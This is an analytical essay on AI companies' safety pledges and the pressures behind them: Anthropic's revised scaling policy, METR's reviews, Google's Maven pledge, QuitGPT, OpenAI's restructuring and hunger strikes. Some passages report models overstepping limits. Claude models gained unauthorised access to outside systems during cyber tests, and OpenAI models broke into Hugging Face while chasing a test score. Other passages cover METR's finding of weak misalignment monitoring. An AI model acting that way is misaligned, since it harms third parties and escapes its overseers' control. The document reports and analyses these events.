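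Anthropic did keep the part of the promise that came due first. In May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards, including software that detects and blocks help with biological weapons. It had warned in 2023 that the requirements for this level would be "difficult, binding constraints", but later reported that it had met them at reasonable cost.

### The new wording

Anthropic replaced the policy on 24 February 2026. Its replacement, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide recommendations are more demanding, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

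Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which it defines as able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has made that case, it will delay until its own precautions are as good.

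Neither promise applies in a close race with at least one careless rival, the situation that worries Anthropic most. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has reversed its default. It used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. Now it starts from weaker ones and will add to them if competitors do more or if it is clearly ahead.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added new duties. It will publish a risk report every three to six months and maintain a public list of safety goals, which it says are "not hard commitments". It also promised to make a significant effort to match any better safeguard that a competitor adopts, if it can do so at a similar cost. Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times in less than five months, reaching version 3.4 by July.

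### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on every developer. If one company paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that had paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic (2026) adds three practical difficulties:

- Tests can't show clearly when a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which rules out a strong argument that the risk is low but doesn't prove that it is high. By the time a laboratory trial has finished, more powerful models are available.
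- Governments have become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so evidence of danger has not led to the joint action that Anthropic had hoped for.
- One company may be unable to meet the highest standards alone. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had earlier co-founded Open Philanthropy and is the kind of sympathetic insider that collaborative campaigners hope for. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said so, although people could easily have got the impression that the company was binding itself. Williams and Freund report another argument for the change, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed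 a threshold, since admitting it could trigger a costly pause.

Critics replied that the commitments were meant to tie Anthropic's hands. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider safety promises from any AI company worthless. Chris Painter, METR's director, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single step seems bad enough to stop for (Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*). Engadget also linked the timing to Pentagon pressure on Anthropic over military use of its models. Anthropic's explanation doesn't mention that dispute.

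Williams and Freund were critical at first but later offered a qualified defence. They had never thought a pause was likely, and they would rather a company be honest about its limits than retain a promise it wouldn't honour. But they say Anthropic let people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

Karnofsky has a case that Anthropic did not break its word, since the policy allowed for revision and the company published its reasons. But the problem of careless rivals was no surprise in 2026, and it is the main reason anyone would want a company to promise a pause in advance. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared, having to stop while others went on, had "not yet arisen". The promise was not durable, because Anthropic gave it up before it had required a pause.

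### Four companies weaken their pledges

The Future of Life Institute's Index lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta alongside Anthropic as companies that weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached a danger threshold. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Index doesn't date each change, so it's unclear whether the others were following Anthropic, as Williams and Freund had feared some would.

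For the Index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic came first with only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The four companies that retreated were also the four with the highest grades, but four of the five companies below them had no full framework to weaken. Counting broken promises therefore favors companies that never made any.

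Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies now plan to release new systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is a harsh reading, but Anthropic's new policy does allow the company to go ahead when industry-wide risk is high, if it explains why its own contribution is acceptable and its board approves. The institute campaigns for slower AI development, and several panel members are known for similar views, so their grades are open to dispute. But anyone can check the count of weakened pledges against the companies' own documents.

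### What access allowed METR to see

The best evidence for collaboration comes from METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, which rely on material that protesters would never see. For the first review, in 2025, METR read redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on the danger of sabotage by two Claude models. It asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation, and both the report and the review changed as a result. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of AI that automates research, and expected the company to revise the public version.

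METR learned less when it had less access. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and received a little extra information from the company. The model solved some tasks that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR concluded that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy for METR to estimate an upper limit on its abilities.

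That August, Anthropic reported a low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only the internal version of the report. They thought Anthropic was probably right, mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of its safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

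The internal version also contained examples Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to believe the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have discovered this.

Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and its comments led to minor changes that didn't alter the conclusions. So METR could criticise the company freely in this case only because Anthropic allowed it.

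Preparing for an outside review can also help a company find incidents it has missed. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set they had previously missed, which contained a fourth incident. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

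### From visitor to embedded evaluator

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so immediately. In October, the company gave six METR staff workspace, company hardware, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team. The Japanese article *Anthropic Gives Six METR Evaluators Employee-Level Access* (Akinai, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish.

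The first results of closer access appeared in November. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic provided a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say that it had done so and whether the missing material mattered. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed the threshold meant to give early warning that AI was speeding up AI research.

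Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff for the job and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks many of these relationships would disqualify an accountant from auditing a company.

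The worry about independence is reasonable, but METR's published criticism suggests that Anthropic hasn't captured it. A partner that only protected the company's reputation probably wouldn't write that Anthropic's monitoring looked worse from the inside. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority, because Anthropic's policy leaves the final decision to its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. METR can embarrass the company but can't delay a release.

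Selection is a problem here too, because most of this evidence comes from one company that volunteered for scrutiny and may not show what an evaluator could get from a reluctant one. But METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in early 2026 in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies. The Index gives no sign of comparable openness at xAI, where its reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

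### The threat of regulation

Cooperation does not explain all of this, because the companies were also expecting laws. When the White House announced the 2023 commitments, it also promised "decisive action to keep Americans safe". Anthropic wrote that it had designed its first policy partly in the spirit of emerging government proposals in Britain, the European Union and the United States. A company that expects laws might volunteer early to influence them or to make them seem unnecessary. Even polite talks with a government that can legislate never quite fit the definition of collaboration, because the government can threaten to pass a law.

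Later events support this objection. Anthropic cited American federal policy's turn towards competitiveness as one of its reasons for dropping the promise to pause. Meanwhile, as legal deadlines approached in some American states and the European Union, the Index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks. Companies did more of what the law was about to require, but four of these five retreated from a promise that went beyond it.

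But the threat of regulation can't fully explain what the companies promised. All the large developers faced it in 2023, but only Anthropic, which had been working with ARC Evals, published a scaling policy that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. Even where the prospect of a law explains why companies made commitments, cooperation seems to have shaped the content. An early advocate of these policies wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation.

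### Promises to publish, to test and to stop

Promises to publish have lasted best. Several companies published late or not at all, but the large American developers have kept their frameworks and mostly expanded them. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026, and the second was unusually frank. Mowshowitz had doubted that these reports would be worth much, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* admitted to having been wrong and noted that Anthropic had disclosed a good deal it could have kept quiet. One disclosure concerned unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

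The record on testing is more mixed. OpenAI gave its testers less time in 2025, yet the Index ranked it first for risk assessment in 2026 because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with various outside testers. A company can test for more dangers while spending less time on each.

Promises to stop have done worst, most likely because of their cost. A report takes staff time and may cause some embarrassment. A pause loses customers to rivals for as long as it lasts, and it would come just when a company had a valuable new model to sell. Money already spent on safeguards doesn't make the next pause any cheaper. The promise was easy to make because its cost was years away, as with a climate target for 2050.

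A promise to pause can do some good even if the company never pauses. Anthropic says that its old policy pushed it to build better safeguards, because it could not release its next models without them. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible. It suggests that the new policy gave up that pressure as well as a pause that might never have happened, because Anthropic can miss the goals on its new list and still release a model.

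Companies have also slowed down without firmly promising to. After the incidents of summer 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. Both had already weakened their pledges to pause. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns against relying too much on outside verification, because companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to check and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Checking whether a company has slowed a training run is simpler, and embedded evaluators with access to its systems should be able to do it.

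## The AI record: what public and employee pressure has obtained

The oldest promise that public pressure won from an AI company is Google's 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. Google kept it for almost seven years and then deleted it. None of the White House or Seoul promises has existed that long yet. Later campaigns have asked for anything from a timely safety report to an end to AI development.

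### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, a programme that uses machine learning to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. Gizmodo revealed in March 2018 that Google was helping. Employees told the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, in a letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the project at once and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. About 4,000 employees signed the letter, and about a dozen resigned.

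At the beginning of June, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai published AI principles under which Google would not design AI for weapons whose main purpose was to injure people, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. Staff had asked for an immediate end to the project and a ban on all warfare technology, so the end came later and the ban was narrower than they had wanted.

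Conceding cost Google little revenue at the time. Press reports put the initial contract at about $9 million, although Google hoped for much more work to follow. Google also feared the publicity. A senior scientist had warned colleagues months earlier to avoid any mention of AI when they announced the deal, in an email that the New York Times later published.

The pledge affected what Google sold. In October 2018 the company withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and partly because it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. But other contractors took over Project Maven, so the protest had less effect on the Pentagon than on Google.

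By 2024 employees had lost much of their influence. That April, Google fired about 50 employees after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government. In May, about 200 people at Google DeepMind signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts, and TIME reported in August that they had received no meaningful answer. Meanwhile, OpenAI had removed its general ban on military uses, and Meta and Anthropic were making their models available to American defence agencies.

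Google deleted the promises on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead in AI. In December the Pentagon launched an AI platform for its staff with Google's Gemini as the first model. As the threat-and-cost model predicts, Google dropped the promises once keeping them meant giving up more business and the people who had demanded them could do the company less harm.

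### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

On 27 February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, because it would not allow them to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to run its models on the Pentagon's classified network. The QuitGPT campaign had begun earlier that month over a large political donation by OpenAI's president. It now accused the company of putting profit before public safety and urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

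The organisers soon claimed that more than 1.5 million people had taken part. According to Farrant, in *Cancel ChatGPT*, that total included people who had only shared a message on social media or signed up on the campaign's website. A later claim of 2.5 million was based on pledges, social media shares and app usage data, according to the Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal*. Neither number shows how many people stopped using or paying for ChatGPT.

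Independent data confirm that there was a reaction but don't show a mass departure. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites figures from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower showing that US uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose 295% on Saturday, 28 February, compared with the day before. Many headlines repeated this number, but it measures the change in daily uninstalls, not how many people left. An increase from 1,000 to 3,950 uninstalls would give the same percentage as one from 100,000 to 395,000.

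American downloads of ChatGPT fell by 13% on Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, leaving them about 17% below Friday's level. Downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% and then 51%, roughly doubling in two days. But ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI’s defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's daily mobile users at 250.5 million worldwide despite the backlash. Even if all 2.5 million claimed participants had been daily users who left for good, they would have been 1% of that total. The share of revenue lost could have been larger or smaller, since only some users pay.

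Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an amendment that would bar the use of OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of US citizens, and wrote that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday" (eWeek, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*). He also conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy" (Windows Central, *Sam Altman backpedals as ChatGPT uninstalls surge 295%*). The campaigners' complaint about autonomous weapons did not lead to a similar amendment.

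The boycott probably had some influence, because the change came so quickly and answered one of the campaigners' main accusations. But OpenAI was under pressure from others too. Hundreds of Google employees and dozens at OpenAI had signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their companies to refuse the uses that Anthropic had refused. The head of OpenAI's hardware team resigned over the contract a few days after the amendment, which suggests strong feelings inside the company. Anthropic was also visibly gaining customers because it had refused. Altman may have cared more about losing researchers to Anthropic than about losing users.

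Like Target, OpenAI also had to consider what the other side, in its case the Trump administration, could do to it if it conceded more. The administration had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the talks failed, according to FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026), and the president had said that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's technology.

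OpenAI amended its Pentagon contract but kept it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the amendment is being followed, because the models run on a classified network. The one-day jump in uninstalls also doesn't show how many users stayed away.

### A late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A model card describes what a model can do and how its developer tested it. Google called the release experimental. It published a short card about three weeks later, after critical press coverage, and a fuller version at the end of April.

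PauseAI, a group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI, accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. About 60 people held a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office on 30 June. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's open letter to the company. The letter asked only that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and name the outside bodies that test each model.

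Google did not publicly accept these terms, replying that it was already honouring its commitments. The late report can't count as a victory for the protesters, since it came out two months before they gathered.

Google later moved towards what the parliamentarians wanted, publishing a model card for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model that November. But by then Google had signed the European Union's code of practice, and California had passed SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its release. The parliamentarians' letter may have made another late report more embarrassing, but Google would soon have had to publish on time anyway.

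### OpenAI's nonprofit and the attorneys general

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity and later set up a company under the charity's control. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end the charity's control and turn the company into a public benefit corporation, which must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The charity would have received shares in return.

A broad campaign opposed the plan. Dozens of California nonprofits petitioned the state's attorney general. In April 2025 former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, which asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the charity in charge. The Midas Project compiled a public archive of complaints about OpenAI's leadership. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now owned a competitor, was suing to stop the change.

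These critics could embarrass OpenAI, but the attorneys general of California, where it was headquartered, and Delaware, where it was incorporated, could block its restructuring. State law makes them responsible for ensuring that charitable assets serve their charitable purpose. Delay could also hurt OpenAI financially, because SoftBank, a Japanese investor, could reduce a planned investment by $10 billion if the restructuring was not finished by the end of 2025.

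In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control after all, and credited its talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. They let the restructuring go ahead in October on several conditions:

- The charity appoints and can remove the company's directors.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
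- A safety committee that belongs to the charity's board can require safeguards, and can halt the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The power to halt a release closely resembles the pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 and dropped in 2026. But OpenAI made its promises to officials who can take it to court, so it can't drop them by revising a policy.

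The campaigners did not get everything. The company no longer caps its investors' profits, and nearly all the charity's directors also joined the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. The terms allow the committee to stop a dangerous model but do not require it to. The hard decision will come when a valuable model has worrying test results.

OpenAI also fought back. In 2025, as part of its defence against Musk, it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, including The Midas Project, for information about their funding and communications. Like Exxon's lawsuit against its shareholders, the subpoenas made criticism more expensive for small groups, even though OpenAI conceded much of what they wanted.

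### Marches and hunger strikes

Most street protests against AI companies have asked them to stop development altogether. In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of the group Stop AI, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office with a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Reichstadter ended the strike after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), and Anthropic continued to develop frontier AI.

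The protest inspired Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, to fast outside Google DeepMind in London. His demand was more modest. He wanted Hassabis to say that the company would halt if its competitors did. His strike ended sooner, also without a commitment. In an interview in Davos the following January, Hassabis was asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined, and he answered "I think so." This was close to what Trazzi had wanted, but a reply to a journalist's hypothetical question doesn't bind Google to anything.

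The crowds grew in 2026, though not steadily. *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) describes a July march past the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 20 October, a new nonprofit called Irreplaceable organised walkouts in 50 American cities and colleges to demand a freeze on AI development. KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports that only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office. Irreplaceable mainly wants Congress to regulate AI, so the companies were not its main target.

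More than 100 people demonstrated outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November, the day the company went public. In *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*, Pho (2026) reports seeing police handcuff at least four people who had blocked the doors, including Reichstadter.

Four days later Elliot Callender, 22, began another hunger strike there. Callender wants Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists eight conditions, any one of which would end the fast. They include an international treaty against AI development, an order by California or the federal government to halt self-improving AI, and a decision by Anthropic to stop all its AI work and spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a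 treaty. Others, such as a collapse of civil infrastructure, don't depend on the company's choices.

One condition, that Anthropic put a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products, is far easier to meet. The company had already told investors about such risks in the prospectus for its share sale, and anyone could check whether the warning was there. Callender planned to take the same demand to OpenAI next, which should make it easier for Anthropic to accept, since a company loses less by conceding if it expects its rival to face the same campaign. Still, few companies would want that warning beside every answer their product gives.

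Callender's leverage is bad publicity. *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026) quotes Callender as saying that it would look bad for Anthropic if the fast had to last more than 40 days. Anthropic did not immediately answer a request for comment from Davis, and Callender was still there on 2 December, the tenth day (Pho, 2026, *From hunger strikes to human barricades*).

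### Did the protests slow Anthropic down?

On 30 November, a week into the strike, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the next round of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic Delays Next AI Model Training as Sabotage Allegations Swirl* (Wright, 2026) adds that the company was moving more than 100 employees from pretraining to safety and security work, and would wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop a more capable one. This last measure directly concerns the practice Callender was protesting, but only delays it by two weeks.

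The hunger strike is unlikely to have caused the delay, because Anthropic had already mentioned the delay to Axios by 24 November, the strike's second day. Amodei wrote that the company needed the time to improve its security and the alignment of its models, and that it had acted "proactively" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That explanation may be incomplete, since the company was facing criticism from many sides that month. But no protester had asked for a six-week delay, and Amodei did not present it as a response to anyone's demand.

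*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gave the clearest reply so far to those who want a halt. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build it first and its benefits are so great, but agreed that companies need to slow down. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) welcomed the essay but disagreed about stopping. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, thinks companies should pause as soon as possible to gain time for an agreement with China. On this view, a six-week delay is far too short, because making very advanced AI safe will take many years.

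The marchers had not obtained a pause from OpenAI, but the company had paused some training earlier in the year after an accident with its own models. In July, OpenAI models that were trying to score well on a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

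### The statement of 18 November

The day before Anthropic's share sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised a signed public statement attacking the company's reputation, which it announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026). *The MisAnthropic Statement* says that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first", and that it "is not a safe AI company". It also accuses the company of quietly weakening its safety pledges.

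The signatories are unusually varied. They include both AI safety researchers and accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible (Constantin, 2026, *Not a safe AI company*). The economist Oliver Hart, who co-wrote *Exit versus Voice*, also signed. By 24 November, the list had more than 1,000 names (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*).

The signatories' views were so varied that they could hardly have agreed on a demand. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the center, said that they "disagree on almost everything". Some want Anthropic to stop, while others object to its support for regulation. The statement ends with a call to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to gain power, and a company can't concede to that. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a campaign needs a demand as well as a threat.

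The statement did not visibly deter investors. The next day Anthropic raised more than $81 billion, the largest sum in any first sale of shares, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The statement may still have affected investors, since we don't know what they would have paid without it. Shortly after the sale, Amodei wrote that the company would not bend to "either business or political pressure".

The statement might do more harm to Anthropic among researchers choosing where to work. Amodei writes in his essay that many employees joined because of Anthropic's responsible practices. If enough candidates come to believe these practices are mostly branding, the company loses one of its advantages over richer competitors, though the effect would take months to show.

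### A lawsuit to halt development

On 12 November 2026, a group of nonprofits including Public Citizen, an American consumer organisation, sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court. They asked the court to block further development of the most advanced models. Claims Journal reported that the suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and quotes the companies' own leaders on the danger to humanity.

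The case is too new to have obtained anything. Unlike a march, it requires the companies to respond, and a court order would apply to all five at once, so none would fear falling behind the other four. But the nonprofits have asked for much more than the attorneys general wanted from OpenAI. A judge would have to accept that a general law on business practices allows a court to halt an industry. If the case survives early motions to dismiss, the plaintiffs may obtain internal documents, which could be useful even if they lose.

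### What employees can threaten

Employees have won some of the quickest concessions. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI told departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, had refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Altman apologised, and within a week the company released former employees from the agreements. The demand was easy to meet, former employees could check that the company had met it, and OpenAI was trying to hire from a small group of experts who knew about the story.

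Employees also showed their power in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the board gave in within five days. They used that power against a board that had the authority to put safety first, and many of them were about to sell shares whose value depended on the company's success.

Amodei describes a quieter form of the same influence. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies then become much more interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an obvious interest in presenting the company as a good example, and his essay names no practice that spread this way. But his account fits the view in *Exit versus Voice* that scarce workers have more power over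 a company than its customers do.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers signed a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Amodei and several chief scientists also signed, so it was hardly a protest against management. According to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), critics complained that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the companies could stop themselves.

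The petition may still have made it easier for companies to act. When Anthropic announced temporary changes to its pace around the start of September, it referred to the letter and said it would soon explain how it meant to contribute. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step but the industry needed predictable and verifiable pacing, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Later that month, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. But the Hugging Face breach had already alarmed both executives and staff, so it is hard to tell how much the petition added.

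*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, who said that by November many staff no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some staff wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

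These doubts give more leverage than a petition from outsiders, because a company can't train or release a frontier model without the employees who have them. Those employees also know things that protesters have to guess, such as how a model behaved in unpublished tests. If a senior researcher resigned and publicly explained why, either company would have difficulty dismissing the explanation as uninformed.

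But doubts become pressure only when employees act on them together. Mills' sources are anonymous, and it's unclear how many colleagues agree with them. They seem to disagree about the remedy, since some think the problem is fixable. One idea under discussion is to keep the strongest models for internal use. This would reduce the public's risk from misuse, but the company could still be free to use those models for its own research. Anthropic's share sale has also just made many of its employees rich on paper, which may make them feel freer to leave or give them a strong reason to hope that development continues.

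### Which demands companies met

| Campaign | Main demand | Response | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff, 2018 | End Project Maven, no warfare technology | Let the contract lapse, pledged not to build weapons | Deleted the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI's former staff, 2024 | End the ban on criticism | Released them within a week | No known reversal |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Safety reports on a fixed timetable | Denied any breach | Published the next major model's card at launch, as laws on this approached |
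| OpenAI restructuring, 2025 | Keep the charity in control | Agreed, on terms that attorneys general can enforce | In force, but the power to halt a release is the hard test |
| QuitGPT, 2026 | Quit ChatGPT over the Pentagon deal | Added a limit on surveillance | Kept the contract, and outsiders can't check the limit |
| Marches and hunger strikes, 2025–26 | Mostly to stop development | No agreement to stop | Anthropic delayed training for its own stated reasons |
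| Statement of November 2026 | None that a company could accept | Anthropic went public as planned | Too early to know |
| Lawsuit of November 2026 | Halt frontier development | The companies must answer in court | Undecided |

Companies have sometimes met narrow demands, especially when they gave up little by doing so and someone could check that they had. They have not agreed to any demand to stop, partly because they would be giving up far more. But the campaigns also had different supporters. Employees or state officials backed the successful ones, while the marches and hunger strikes mostly involved small numbers of outsiders. So the record isn't evidence that a request to stop would fail if thousands of researchers made it and were prepared to quit.

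Narrow demands can also fail. Callender's demand for a warning label is very specific, but Anthropic had not accepted it by early December. Google's weapons pledge was reasonably clear, but the company dropped it once competitors were selling to the Pentagon. OpenAI's promises about its charity are the only costly concessions that an official has the legal power to enforce.

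## Which findings carry over to frontier AI developers

In a 2023 post, Harris urged AI safety groups to copy the animal movement. Researchers at places like GovAI advised on policy, and PauseAI wanted the largest training runs to stop, but Harris saw no group in between with permanent staff who pressed specific companies for specific changes, starting with friendly meetings and going public if those failed. Animal groups had many such teams, and companies had by then fulfilled 88% of the cage-free pledges that had come due. Harris also cited activists who had disrupted the supply of drugs for lethal injections, and campaigns that had probably led Starbucks to adopt Fair Trade coffee sooner.

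The 88% figure came from pledges with early deadlines, and companies did far worse with the pledges due in 2025. So the precedent was weaker evidence about lasting promises than it looked. AI developers may also be too unlike food companies for the same tactics to work.

### A former egg campaigner's doubts

Johnston, who had recently left The Humane League and later started The Midas Project, answered Harris the next day. Johnston liked the idea but worried about the cost of giving in. In Johnston's experience, a food company agreed when fighting a campaign would cost more than conceding, which is close to Baron and Diermeier's rule. Going cage-free makes one ingredient somewhat more expensive, so the company knows roughly how much it would lose. But an AI developer that falls behind might lose its whole market. Google had more than 90% of web searches in 2023 and still went into emergency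 mode when Microsoft added a chatbot to Bing.

Harris replied that the race also makes a developer easier to hurt. If a few weeks' lead is worth a great deal of money, a campaign that could delay the company that long is a serious threat. Johnston largely accepted this about three weeks later.

Some simple algebra shows when Harris is right. Let v be the value of one week's lead, and suppose the demand would delay the company by T weeks. If the company refuses, the campaign has a chance p of delaying it by d weeks. The company concedes when

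p × d × v ≥ T × v, which is the same as p × d ≥ T.

When a campaign threatens to delay a company and its demand would also cause delay, the value of the company's lead doesn't affect whether the threat is large enough. If a threatened walkout by researchers has a 0.3 chance of delaying the company by ten weeks, the expected delay is three weeks. That should win a demand that would delay the company by two weeks, but not a six-month pause. Bad publicity mostly costs money instead, so the more a week's lead is worth, the less delay a given amount of bad publicity can win. Employees, courts and officials who can block a release therefore have an advantage over people with petitions.

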